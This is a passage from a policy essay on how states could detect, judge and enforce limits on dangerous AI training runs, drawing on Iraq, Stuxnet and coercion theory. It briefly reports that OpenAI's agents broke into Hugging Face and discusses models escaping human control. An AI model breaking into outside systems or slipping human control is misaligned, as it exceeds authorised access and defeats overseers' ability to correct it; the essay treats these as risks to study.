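A government that wants other states to accept such a strike must persuade them that the AI project exists, that it is doing the work it is suspected of, and that the result would be dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next. A satellite photograph can show a large data center but not what its chips are computing. A stolen work schedule could prove that a training run was under way without showing whether people would lose control of the finished model.

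Uncertainty at each step also lowers the overall probability of a catastrophe. Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that a hidden data center exists. If it does, they are 70 percent sure that it is training a model above an agreed limit, and they give such a model a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 11 percent. Someone who saw the same intelligence but gave such a model a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would put the overall chance at about 53 percent.

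Spies can do little to settle that disagreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They cite a 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

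### What outsiders can see

A large project is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well detection methods work as data centers get smaller. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container.

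Sales records also help. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unexplained, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others can't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is hiding it.

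Investigators could also look for purchases of other specialized equipment, or for news reports and social media posts about construction, as Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The behavior of a project's staff can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because physicists there had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers and power grid records as further sources of evidence in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But they note that a project might generate its own power instead of using the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

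It is much harder to learn what the chips are for. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official announcements and found inconsistencies, so the images are a useful check on companies' claims. But *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concedes that satellites cannot see the chips inside the buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better information, such as from identity checks on computing providers' customers, the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A large cluster is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous training run.

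No existing instrument can show what a half-trained AI model will do, whereas Cold War inspectors could sometimes identify banned weapons by measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

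Algorithms and safety measures are almost invisible from outside, so a careful laboratory and a reckless one may look alike, with the same building, chips and power use. An informant could report that the developers had skipped their safety tests, but even the developers may not understand the danger, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

People are tempted to guess when they run out of evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an online commentary, suggests that a huge, heavily guarded complex with signs of underground construction could hide an AGI data center. That is possible, but guards and digging are normal at any large military headquarters.

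### Proving a negative

An accused government would have trouble clearing itself. It could open one building to inspectors, but it couldn't show that it had no dangerous project elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. In *Proving the Negative*, published by War on the Rocks in August 2026, he imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all training runs above a certain size. Inspectors who checked a cluster would also learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power and which sites did national security work. Better software would help them find more cheating, but it would also let them extract more secrets from data that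 had seemed harmless. The inspected government would therefore restrict access. That would leave the other side with more doubt, and opponents of the agreement there would use that doubt to demand still more access.

Daley considers the acceptable amount of doubt a political choice. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. No seismologist had worked out either number. Some months later, he refused inspections altogether. Opponents of a full test ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible but hard to do, and each side chose the assumptions about geology and digging that suited it.

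Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state kept the rule, and joint tests of how easily a cheat could fool it. He is writing about early warning, but the politics would be worse if an airstrike were possible. Officials who wanted to attack could treat every gap in the evidence as a sign of a hidden cluster, and opponents could demand proof that nobody could supply.

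### The weapons Iraq did not have

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program.

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. In the next paragraph of the same estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment reprinted, they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs, and blamed this on Iraqi deception. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the suspicion was reasonable. But it made the claim that Iraq had weapons very hard to refute, because if inspectors found none, that could be explained by Iraq hiding them well.

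Some of what the intelligence described did not exist. American officials relied heavily on a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. In other cases analysts misjudged the purpose of real objects, as they had with China's nuclear plants in 1964. Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, but they were for artillery rockets, as specialists at the US Energy Department had suspected.

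Analysts also had to judge what Saddam Hussein would do with any weapons he had. He had not used his chemical weapons in the 1991 war, and his former foreign minister said this was because of American warnings of retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that intelligence agencies can assess capabilities more easily than intent, but that they should assess intent as rigorously as they can.

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq in his *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*. The arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione replied the same day in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*. He accepted that Powell had shown that Iraq was hiding things, but wrote that most governments had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger. *Contested Case*, a rebuttal published a day later, pointed out that UN inspectors had found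 no weapons of mass destruction in more than 400 inspections over two months.

Many independent experts had made the same mistake as the government. In an account published by Brookings, a participant recalled a meeting of nearly twenty former UN inspectors in spring 2002. Someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did. But the inspectors had served in the same organization and drew on much of the same history, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than twenty separate opinions would have been. In a 2004 review, the British American Security Information Council concluded that the failure to find banned weapons strongly suggested that the inspections had worked.

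Investigators discovered the error in Iraq because they could search for the weapons afterwards. If a government bombed an AI training run, investigators might find out what the developers had been training, but nobody could show whether the finished model would have escaped human control, so the government could keep claiming that its attack had prevented a catastrophe.

### Waxman's answer to uncertainty

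In *The Use of Force Against States That Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009), Matthew Waxman, a Columbia University law professor who had worked in the State and Defense Departments, proposes a narrow exception to the need for Security Council approval. He rejects both the strict reading of the UN Charter and the view that each state has a broad right to act early in self-defense. Under his exception, a state could use force when it was reasonably necessary, judged by objective standards. A government's sincere belief in its own intelligence would not be enough.

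Waxman thinks the law must take into account that the evidence will usually be open to debate. In 1962 the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson could show the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In a 2012 article, *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, Waxman expected future cases to look more like Powell's 2003 case against Iraq, with many pieces of circumstantial evidence that together make a weapons program likely but far from certain. A requirement of virtual certainty would therefore be hard to meet. But Waxman adds that having or seeking such weapons does not by itself justify force, and that the attacker must also consider the other state's intentions.

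An AI case would resemble the Cuban missile crisis even less, because photographs reveal so little about a training run. The test of intent also fits AI poorly, since a laboratory could lose control of its AI without meaning any harm.

When a state's secrecy leaves others in doubt, any standard of reasonableness has to settle whether that doubt counts against the state. In March 2003 Powell argued that the Security Council must not let Iraq shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors. He had a point, since the council had ordered Iraq to account for its weapons and Iraq knew much more about them than anyone else. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them and couldn't fully document the destruction. A government may therefore be innocent even if it can't prove it, and even if that is partly its own fault.

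AI companies also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, because competitors and foreign spies want to steal their models. The penalty for secrecy should therefore depend on what a state has promised. If a treaty member blocked an inspection it had agreed to accept, the others could fairly stop selling it chips until it allowed the inspection. But they should not treat the refusal as a substitute for missing evidence when considering an airstrike.

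### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose intelligence agencies have a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 50 are real violations. A detector catches 90 percent of the real ones and raises a false alarm at 10 percent of the others. It will flag 45 real violations and 95 innocent sites. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, are right, even though the detector classifies 90 percent of the sites correctly.

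If the agencies check those 140 sites with a second detector that is equally accurate and errs independently of the first, it will flag about 41 real violations and nine or ten innocent sites. About 81 percent of the sites with two alarms would be real violations, which is much better than with one detector. But a government that bombed every site with two alarms would still destroy nine or ten innocent ones.

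The second detector must be independent of the first. Measuring heat and then electricity wouldn't qualify, because a cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. If half the innocent sites that set off the first detector also set off the second, two alarms would be right only 46 percent of the time. A report from an employee would be a better check, unless the same employee had put the site on the list.

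The 5 percent figure is also a guess. If only 1 percent of the sites were real violations, a single alarm would be correct about 8 percent of the time. The share could easily be that low in a search for small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and nearly all of them presumably do harmless work.

### Five states, five chances to be wrong

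If several governments are watching the same site and any of them can attack on its own, the decision falls to whichever is most alarmed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this *the unilateralist's curse*. When each of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, one of them will probably overestimate its benefits and take it, even if most of the others judge correctly that it would do harm.

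Suppose five states each misjudge an innocent site 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. All five would judge it correctly 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so if each could act alone, at least one would attack by mistake in the other 41 percent of cases. If three of the five had to agree, they would attack an innocent site less than 1 percent of the time. These mistakes would happen even if none of the states were selfish, so the unilateralist's curse comes on top of any bias a leading power has against its rivals.

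The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If each state also recognizes a real violation 90 percent of the time, requiring three of five states to agree would catch 99 percent of real violations, but requiring all five would catch only 59 percent. On MIRI's proposed council of two, honest mistakes alone would block action in 19 percent of real cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat the vetoes in the UN Security Council as another form of the unilateralist's curse, since one overly pessimistic member can block a good plan.

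States that share intelligence lose some of the benefit of voting. Suppose each of the five is still wrong about 10 percent of innocent sites, but half of those errors come from false reports that mislead all five at once. At least three would then be wrong together about roughly 5 percent of innocent sites, six times as often as before. Several allied governments believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because they had shared intelligence.

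Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless recommend sharing data and reasoning as a first defense against the curse. That is good advice when each state holds different evidence, but five governments that hold the same piece of evidence may count it five times. A coalition could reduce this risk by having each member's analysts record their conclusions and the sources of their evidence before they see anyone else's.

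If other governments have seen similar photographs of a data center and are not worried, a state deciding alone whether to attack should take their lack of concern as evidence that it might be wrong. In the mathematical model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the benefit an actor should expect before going ahead almost doubles when the number of possible actors rises from two to four.

The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not clearly favor those who conform, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But a free society can usually survive a mistaken leak, while a mistaken airstrike kills people and may start a war.

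### What waiting costs

Checking an alarm with a second detector takes time, and some real projects may finish during the wait. In the earlier example, a government that attacked all 140 sites after one alarm would stop 45 real violations and destroy 95 innocent sites. If it waited a week for the second detector, and one in ten of the real projects finished during that week, it would stop about 36 real violations and destroy nine or ten innocent sites. Waiting would spare about 85 innocent sites but let about nine more real projects through, roughly half because they finished in time and half because the second detector missed them.

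Most governments would be willing to wait if those nine would only give their owners a better model, but someone who thinks any one of them could kill everyone would not. Daley warns that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

But during the week, a government could demand an explanation and ask the developer to pause the training run while inspectors visit. An innocent developer would lose only some time. If the developer refused to pause, the government would still not know what the developer was training, but it would have a stronger reason to stop supplying the developer with chips.

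### A different standard for each measure

Verbal standards of evidence leave a lot of room for argument. A member of MIRI's proposed treaty could claim that a single alarm was "credible evidence". Waxman recalls that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign would not rule out preventive force when the intelligence was "good and defensible". The Heritage Foundation's *Presidential Authority in the War on Terrorism* would allow a pre-emptive attack when the evidence "demonstrates overwhelmingly" that an adversary's behavior, capability and motives all point to an imminent threat. Even this much stricter-sounding standard leaves room for error, since many officials sincerely thought the evidence against Iraq was overwhelming. Requiring near certainty would prevent most mistaken attacks, but it would also rule out force in nearly every case, including some in which the danger was real.

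A better standard would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If an inspection does 1 unit of harm when the site is innocent and prevents 9 units when it is not, it is worth carrying out whenever the chance of a violation is above 10 percent. If an airstrike on an innocent site would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Governments should require more than that, because they tend to be overconfident and other states will copy what they do.

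The benefit of an airstrike is only what it adds to milder measures. If cutting off a site's chips and electricity would stop nine projects in ten, bombing helps only with the tenth. A needless attack on a nuclear power could also kill hundreds of millions of people. Both points count against the objection, open to people who fear extinction, that the harm prevented is so great that even a slight suspicion would justify bombing.

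The table gives one possible scale for a coalition. The percentages are rough judgments of how sure members should be that a violation is occurring.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for an explanation or inspection | One alarm, with its basis stated | About 30 percent |
| Suspension of chip sales | Two independent sources, or one source and a refused inspection | Above 50 percent |
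| Sabotage that disables computers and is unlikely to hurt anyone | Agreement by several agencies on what the site is training | About 90 percent |
| Airstrike | Direct evidence of the training run, reviewed by people outside the attacking governments | Above 95 percent |

A state acting alone should be even more certain, since nobody else would catch its mistakes. But a state could be nearly certain that a project had violated the limit on training and still not know whether training on that scale was dangerous. States would have to settle that question when they agreed on the limit, because no intelligence agency could answer it during a crisis.

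## Should enforcement be secret or declared?

Outside experts can review the evidence used to justify an attack only if someone tells them about the attack. A government that secretly ruined a foreign training run could avoid this review, and the developer might blame its own engineers for the failure.

Almost any attack is secret until it starts, so the choice is whether to admit it afterwards. Even a bombing can go unclaimed, as Israel's 2007 airstrike in Syria did for years. Kennedy's "anonymous airplane" would have been another unclaimed attack.

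### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

By early 1952 Soviet pilots were fighting Americans over North Korea. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites CIA reports that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war and flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow had obvious reasons to hide this, but Washington hid it too, for about half a century.

The political scientist Austin Carson offers an explanation in *Secret Wars*, the book Winter-Levy was reviewing. Neither government wanted the war to spread beyond Korea. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, hawks could have pushed the president into a wider war. By intervening secretly, Moscow also signaled that it cared about the outcome but wanted a limited fight. The theory holds even if the rival discovers the intervention. Carson finds that most attempts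 to hide an intervention from rivals fail and that mainly the public stays unaware, according to War on the Rocks (2019).

Suppose American saboteurs disabled a Chinese data center and the Chinese government found out. If neither government said anything in public, China's leaders could protest privately, answer with a similar operation or let the matter drop. If the American president announced the attack on television, China's leaders would have to respond in front of their own population.

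Carson's explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, John Schuessler writes in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). But Schuessler notes that these were conflicts the great powers could accept losing. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, points to China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. With American troops near its border, China needed a huge army, which it could not have hidden. A government that expected a rival's AI to destroy it would also be unlikely to limit itself to measures small enough to deny.

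Michael Poznansky of the US Naval War College gives a legal reason for secrecy. His book *In the Shadow of International Law*, described on the legal history blog ESCLH (2020), covers American efforts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. He argues that leaders who had no legal excuse for intervening tended to act covertly to avoid openly breaking a rule they wanted others to keep. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the term "hypocrisy costs" for the damage from frequent violations in its notes on an interview with him. A reviewer in Responsible Statecraft (2021) objects that the United States invaded Iraq openly in 2003 without legal justification. But the US government did offer a legal argument, so even a weak one may sometimes be enough for leaders to intervene openly.

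Secrecy also has a legal drawback, because customary law depends on what governments do openly. In *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, Perina (2015) argues, according to Winter-Levy's summary, that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of accepted practice. Even repeated secret sabotage would therefore bring a coalition no closer to a recognized right to stop dangerous training runs.

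### What Stuxnet achieved

The operation behind Stuxnet, the worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, began in 2006. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reconstructed it from interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials. After his false accusations against Iraq, President George W. Bush had little credibility left for a public case against Iran. His advisers had also concluded that an airstrike would inflame the region and might not work.

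Expectations were low. One participant said the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain time. The Americans also wanted to keep Israel from bombing the enrichment plant at Natanz. They thought Israel would hold back only if it could see the sabotage working, so they made it a full partner.

The planners meant Iran to blame bad parts or incompetent staff, and for a while it did. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause. They fired people, and they came to distrust their instruments so much that they reportedly posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

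In the summer of 2010 a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz, and it spread to tens of thousands of computers around the world. Security researchers took it apart and learned what it did, but they could not tell from the code who had written it. President Barack Obama asked his advisers whether to end the operation. They told him it was unclear how much Iran knew and that the worm was still causing damage, so he let the operation continue. Sanger published the officials' account two years later, when the United States had still never admitted using a cyberweapon.

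According to Sanger, internal Obama administration estimates put the delay to Iran's program at 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical. Accounts also differ on when the main damage occurred. Sanger writes that an attack a few weeks after Stuxnet's discovery temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges. In a 2010 report excerpted in D'Ascanio's (2015) legal case study, the Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It considered Stuxnet a reasonable but uncertain explanation.

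Barzashka (2013) went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggesting that the 2009 version of the worm may even have benefited Tehran. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. It might have grown faster without the sabotage, so the figures don't prove that Stuxnet failed. But the most favorable estimate came from the government that ran the operation, and Sanger reports it without the analysis behind it. A short delay seems more likely than a two-year one.

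Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. It first denied that the worm had reached its enrichment plants. Its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, later admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". That restraint fits Carson's theory. But Iran did build up its own cyber forces. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes an Iranian attack in 2012 that destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, followed by attacks that disrupted American banks. Analysts still disagree about whether the bank attacks were revenge for Stuxnet or for sanctions.

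Some writers also credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, though sanctions are at least as plausible a cause. Washington had hoped Israel would not bomb Natanz, and Israel held off in those years but bombed it in 2025. Aanonsen argues that the belief that cyberattacks can substitute for bombing owes much to how scholars and officials have told the Stuxnet story.

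Stuxnet may not be typical of secret sabotage, because people can study only the operations that have come to light. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) describes a program that silently altered the results of precise calculations. Schneier thought it was probably American and wrote that it had been used in Iran years before Stuxnet. Its discoverers date it to 2005, so it stayed out of public view for about two decades. Paganini, in *Fast16*, reports that they call it a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance, a description that would fit a large AI training run.

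### An unexplained failure at an AI laboratory

Large training runs often break down without sabotage, since a cluster of tens of thousands of chips nearly always has some faulty ones. A developer who mistook sabotage for a fault would repair the equipment and start again. The delay might be enough for an attacker who needed three weeks, but it would not persuade the developer to give up the project.

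A developer that suspected sabotage might blame the wrong country. Wildeford warns that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and operating habits. Suppose Chinese investigators are 60 percent sure that the United States ruined a training run, and think the alternatives are a third country or an accident. By their estimate, retaliating against the United States would carry a 40 percent chance of punishing an innocent country. A public denial from the United States would hardly help, because a guilty government would deny it too.

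The attacker might not be a government. OpenAI took days to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could have retaliated before anyone knew that no government had ordered the attack.

Secret sabotage could also make an AI project more dangerous. Stuxnet showed the operators at Natanz normal readings while their centrifuges were breaking. If saboteurs similarly misled an AI laboratory about its own system, the staff would be less able to notice the model behaving dangerously. A government that fears loss of control should therefore prefer shutting a project down completely to leaving it running with hidden faults.

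### Showing others where the limit is

Barnett and Scher argue that deterring a state by threatening sabotage requires clear limits that others can monitor and that the deterring state has communicated. A rival whose project breaks down mysteriously doesn't learn what those limits are. Delaney describes two ways to deter a rival without stating clear limits. A state could start with minor attacks and increase them, so that its rival gradually learned what it would not tolerate. A vague threat can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that no NATO country would ever do so.

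Gradual attacks work as signals only if the target recognizes them and connects them to something it did. A laboratory that enlarged its cluster, tried a new algorithm and hired a rival's scientists in the same month might not be able to tell which step provoked an attack. CNAS adds that AGI may not arrive as a distinct or observable event, so rivals could not simply infer that AGI was the limit.

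A private message would solve the problem for a single target. Washington could tell Beijing what it had done, why, and what would make Washington stop, with neither government commenting in public. This would avoid wrongful blame and let China's leaders back down without humiliation. But it would not warn developers in India, the Gulf states or California, who need the warning as much as the target does if a kind of training could kill everyone.

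A public announcement would let all of them compare the attack with a published rule. But the target's leaders might then feel obliged to retaliate, even if they privately agreed that the project was reckless. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump rejected an airstrike and approved a cyberattack on Iranian missile systems instead. Some scholars whom Aanonsen discusses call this "pressure release", a way to respond without starting a war. Leaders find it much harder to choose such a limited response when their own public is demanding revenge.

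### Can a coalition keep a secret?

Even the United States and Israel, two close allies, had trouble sharing control of the secret Stuxnet operation. When the worm escaped, one of Obama's briefers blamed an Israeli change to the code and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity." A larger coalition would have more trouble keeping track of what each partner was doing, and more people could leak the plan.

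Intelligence agencies share secrets, often on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without permission. A few members of an AI coalition could plan a secret operation under the same condition. But under MIRI's draft treaty, the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it learns, so nobody could use the body to prepare a secret operation against either country.

Secret cyberattacks can also take months to prepare. The Stuxnet team spent months mapping the controls at Natanz and tested the worm on copies of Iran's centrifuges. The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen summarizes, argues that cyber operations generally involve trade-offs among speed, force and control. To be ready for a training run that might last only days, a coalition would have to gain access to members' data centers while those members were still obeying the rules. If the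 members found out, they would have good reason to think the enforcer was cheating.

Scher and colleagues try to combine surprise with openness in Article XII of their draft, which requires the attacker to make a public statement "at initiation or as soon as security permits". That might mean a few hours after an airstrike, but an attacker that used sabotage could argue that security would never permit a statement, because it might want to use the same method again. The draft sets no deadline and does not specify who decides when security permits a statement.

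A long delay in declaring an attack would undermine other parts of the draft. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but a state that does not know who attacked it, or why, cannot tell whether the promise applies. The Executive Council could not review an attack it did not know about. Under Article XI, the target could also accuse a member of misusing force, and the accused would have to reply within five days. If it was responsible, it would have to admit the attack, lie, or break the treaty by not replying. Silence would also conflict with the duty to report self-defense to the Security Council immediately.

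A fixed deadline for disclosure, perhaps 48 hours after the action, would remove most of these conflicts. The attacker would have to say what it had disabled and which rule the project had broken. The draft doesn't require it to reveal its spies or methods, so it could still protect them. But the draft doesn't require evidence either, and a statement without evidence would be little more than an accusation.

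### When each course makes sense

The case for secrecy is strongest when a dangerous training run in a nuclear-armed state is nearly complete and saboteurs could stop it without hurting anyone. A delay of a few weeks might give diplomats time to reach an agreement, and secrecy would spare the state's leaders from having to defend their honor in public. The attacker should still tell those leaders privately what it had done, because they might otherwise mistake the sabotage for an accident or blame someone else.

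Open enforcement is better when a coalition has published a limit, can show that a project broke it, and wants to deter others from doing the same. It also lets voters judge what their government has done. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF, notes that citizens who discover a covert intervention may feel that their leader evaded democratic checks, even if they support the intervention.

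A state acting alone has more reason than a coalition to keep enforcement secret, because it usually has a weaker legal case and no partners who need an explanation. But the secret may not last. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose covert operations more often. If the truth came out after months of denials, other governments would have less reason to believe that state's next warning about a dangerous project.

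Better security at AI laboratories could rule out secret enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a future in which the leading projects are so well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage that only missile strikes can stop them, and calls that situation dangerously unstable. The great powers would probably have the best-protected projects, so secret sabotage might become impossible first in the countries where an open attack would be most likely to start a major war.

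## Whose threat would be believed?

A government that could stop a rival's AI project by threat alone would avoid both the attack and the war that might follow. But the rival has a reason to stop only if it expects to be attacked if it continues and to be left alone if it stops. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's example that "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't."

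Suppose the target sees a chance p of an attack if it defies the demand and a chance q of an attack even if it complies. An attack would cost it C, and continuing the project would gain it G. Defiance is then worth G − pC on average, and compliance is worth −qC, so the target does better to stop when

(p − q) × C > G

Suppose an attack would do the target 100 units of harm, continuing the project is worth 30 units to it, and the chance of an attack if it defies the threat is 50 percent. If the target thinks there is still a 10 percent chance of an attack after it complies, stopping reduces its expected harm by 40 units. That is more than the 30 it gives up, so it stops. If it puts that chance at 30 percent, stopping reduces its expected harm by only 20 units, so it continues, even though the threat is just as serious.

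A harsher attack could make up the difference. With q at 30 percent, the target would stop if C rose above 150. But if the target expects the same treatment whether or not it stops, no C is large enough to make it stop.

### Why strong states often fail

American threats have worked in only 18, 29 or 31 percent of cases, depending on the count, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. These figures may understate what threats can do, because they leave out threats so obvious that nobody tests them. Still, the United States can hurt almost any country, so a lack of power can't explain the failures.

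In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly blames failed coercion on an "assurance dilemma," in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable makes its promise of restraint less believable. Cebul and colleagues argue similarly that a state powerful enough to attack easily today will still be able to do so next year, after the target has given way.

Cebul and colleagues tested the idea on a representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands on the United States. Respondents were more willing to accept the demands when China's threats and assurances were both credible. They found a stronger China's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable. These Americans reacted much as the theory expects Washington's adversaries to react, though leaders in a crisis may not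 behave like people answering a survey.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but never told them everything. During the 1990s, its leaders concluded that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. *When Do Threats Work?* quotes Saddam Hussein telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

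If Washington threatened to attack a Chinese training run, Beijing would have similar doubts. It might expect American chip controls to continue whatever China did about safety. It would know that the United States gained from any setback to China, its main competitor, even if China had complied. Opening Chinese data centers to inspectors would also show a possible attacker where the chips were.

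Pauly suggests remedies for each of these problems. The threatening state can tie each penalty to a single demand, so a partial concession brings some relief. It can restrain partners that might attack anyway. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so the target gives away less by confessing. In Libya's case, the United States and Britain shut out people who might have spoiled a deal, and privately shared intelligence they had gained by penetrating the A. Q. Khan network, which sold nuclear technology on the black market. In 2003, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear program.

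In 2011, eight years after Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs, American and British aircraft helped to topple him. Iran nevertheless accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, so one broken assurance doesn't make all later ones worthless. But the United States withdrew from that agreement, and in February 2026 it attacked Iran while mediators were expecting more talks. A government deciding whether to trust an American promise about its data centers would have to assume a fairly high chance that the promise would be broken.

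Fear can sometimes restrain a state even when nobody has promised to spare it if it complies. Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, without any such promise. But it moved the remaining work underground or into activities it could more easily deny. An AI developer could announce a halt and then divide its chips among smaller, less visible clusters.

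### What a coalition gains and loses

A coalition can make a more believable promise than a leading state not to attack a country that complies, because some of its members would object to such an attack. Those members may also object to attacking a country that hasn't complied, and how this affects the coalition's threat depends on how many states must agree to an attack.

Suppose each member decides independently and would support an attack 80 percent of the time if the target refuses to stop and 20 percent if it stops. The target again loses 100 if it is attacked. The last column of the table shows how much the target saves by stopping.

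| Who must agree to an attack | p | q | (p − q) × C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state acting alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 |
| Both members of a council of two | 0.64 | 0.04 | 60 |
| All five members | 0.33 | Below 0.01 | 33 |
| Any three of five | 0.94 | 0.06 | 88 |
| Any one of five | Above 0.99 | 0.67 | 33 |

Majority voting does best because a few reluctant members can't block an attack and a few aggressive ones can't start one. In this example, a council of two deters no better than a single state, but it attacks compliant countries far less often. If the target holds a veto, p falls to zero for any action that needs the council's approval.

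Under MIRI's draft treaty, any one member may attack. The danger, shown in the last row, is that the target must satisfy the most aggressive of the five. Pauly finds the same problem in Iran's case. Israel could attack Iran without being a party to the nuclear talks, and according to *When Do Threats Work?*, Iran agreed to negotiate only after Israel could no longer make a credible threat.

Another assumption in the table is that members will accept the losses that come with what they vote for. Suppose stopping a project is worth 10 to each of five members, and an attacker would lose 20 through retaliation and reduced trade. Together they would gain 50 and lose 20, but none of them would attack alone. If they shared the loss equally, each would lose 4, yet each would prefer to lose nothing and let the other four cover it. This free-riding also affects milder measures, because a country that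 keeps selling chips to a violator earns money while the others bear the cost of the ban.

A target that expects coalition members to free-ride will doubt the threat. If the chance that each member will support action after defiance drops from 80 to 60 percent, a coalition of five that needs unanimity has only an 8 percent chance of acting, compared with 68 percent if it needs three votes.

Sometimes one member of a coalition has so much at stake that it would bear the whole burden of enforcement itself. The others can then choose to contribute nothing, which leaves the coalition's threat open to the same doubts as that state's own promises. Fear of extinction would make free-riding less of a problem, because every member would have an enormous stake in success, but each might still wait for another to act and face the retaliation.

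### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

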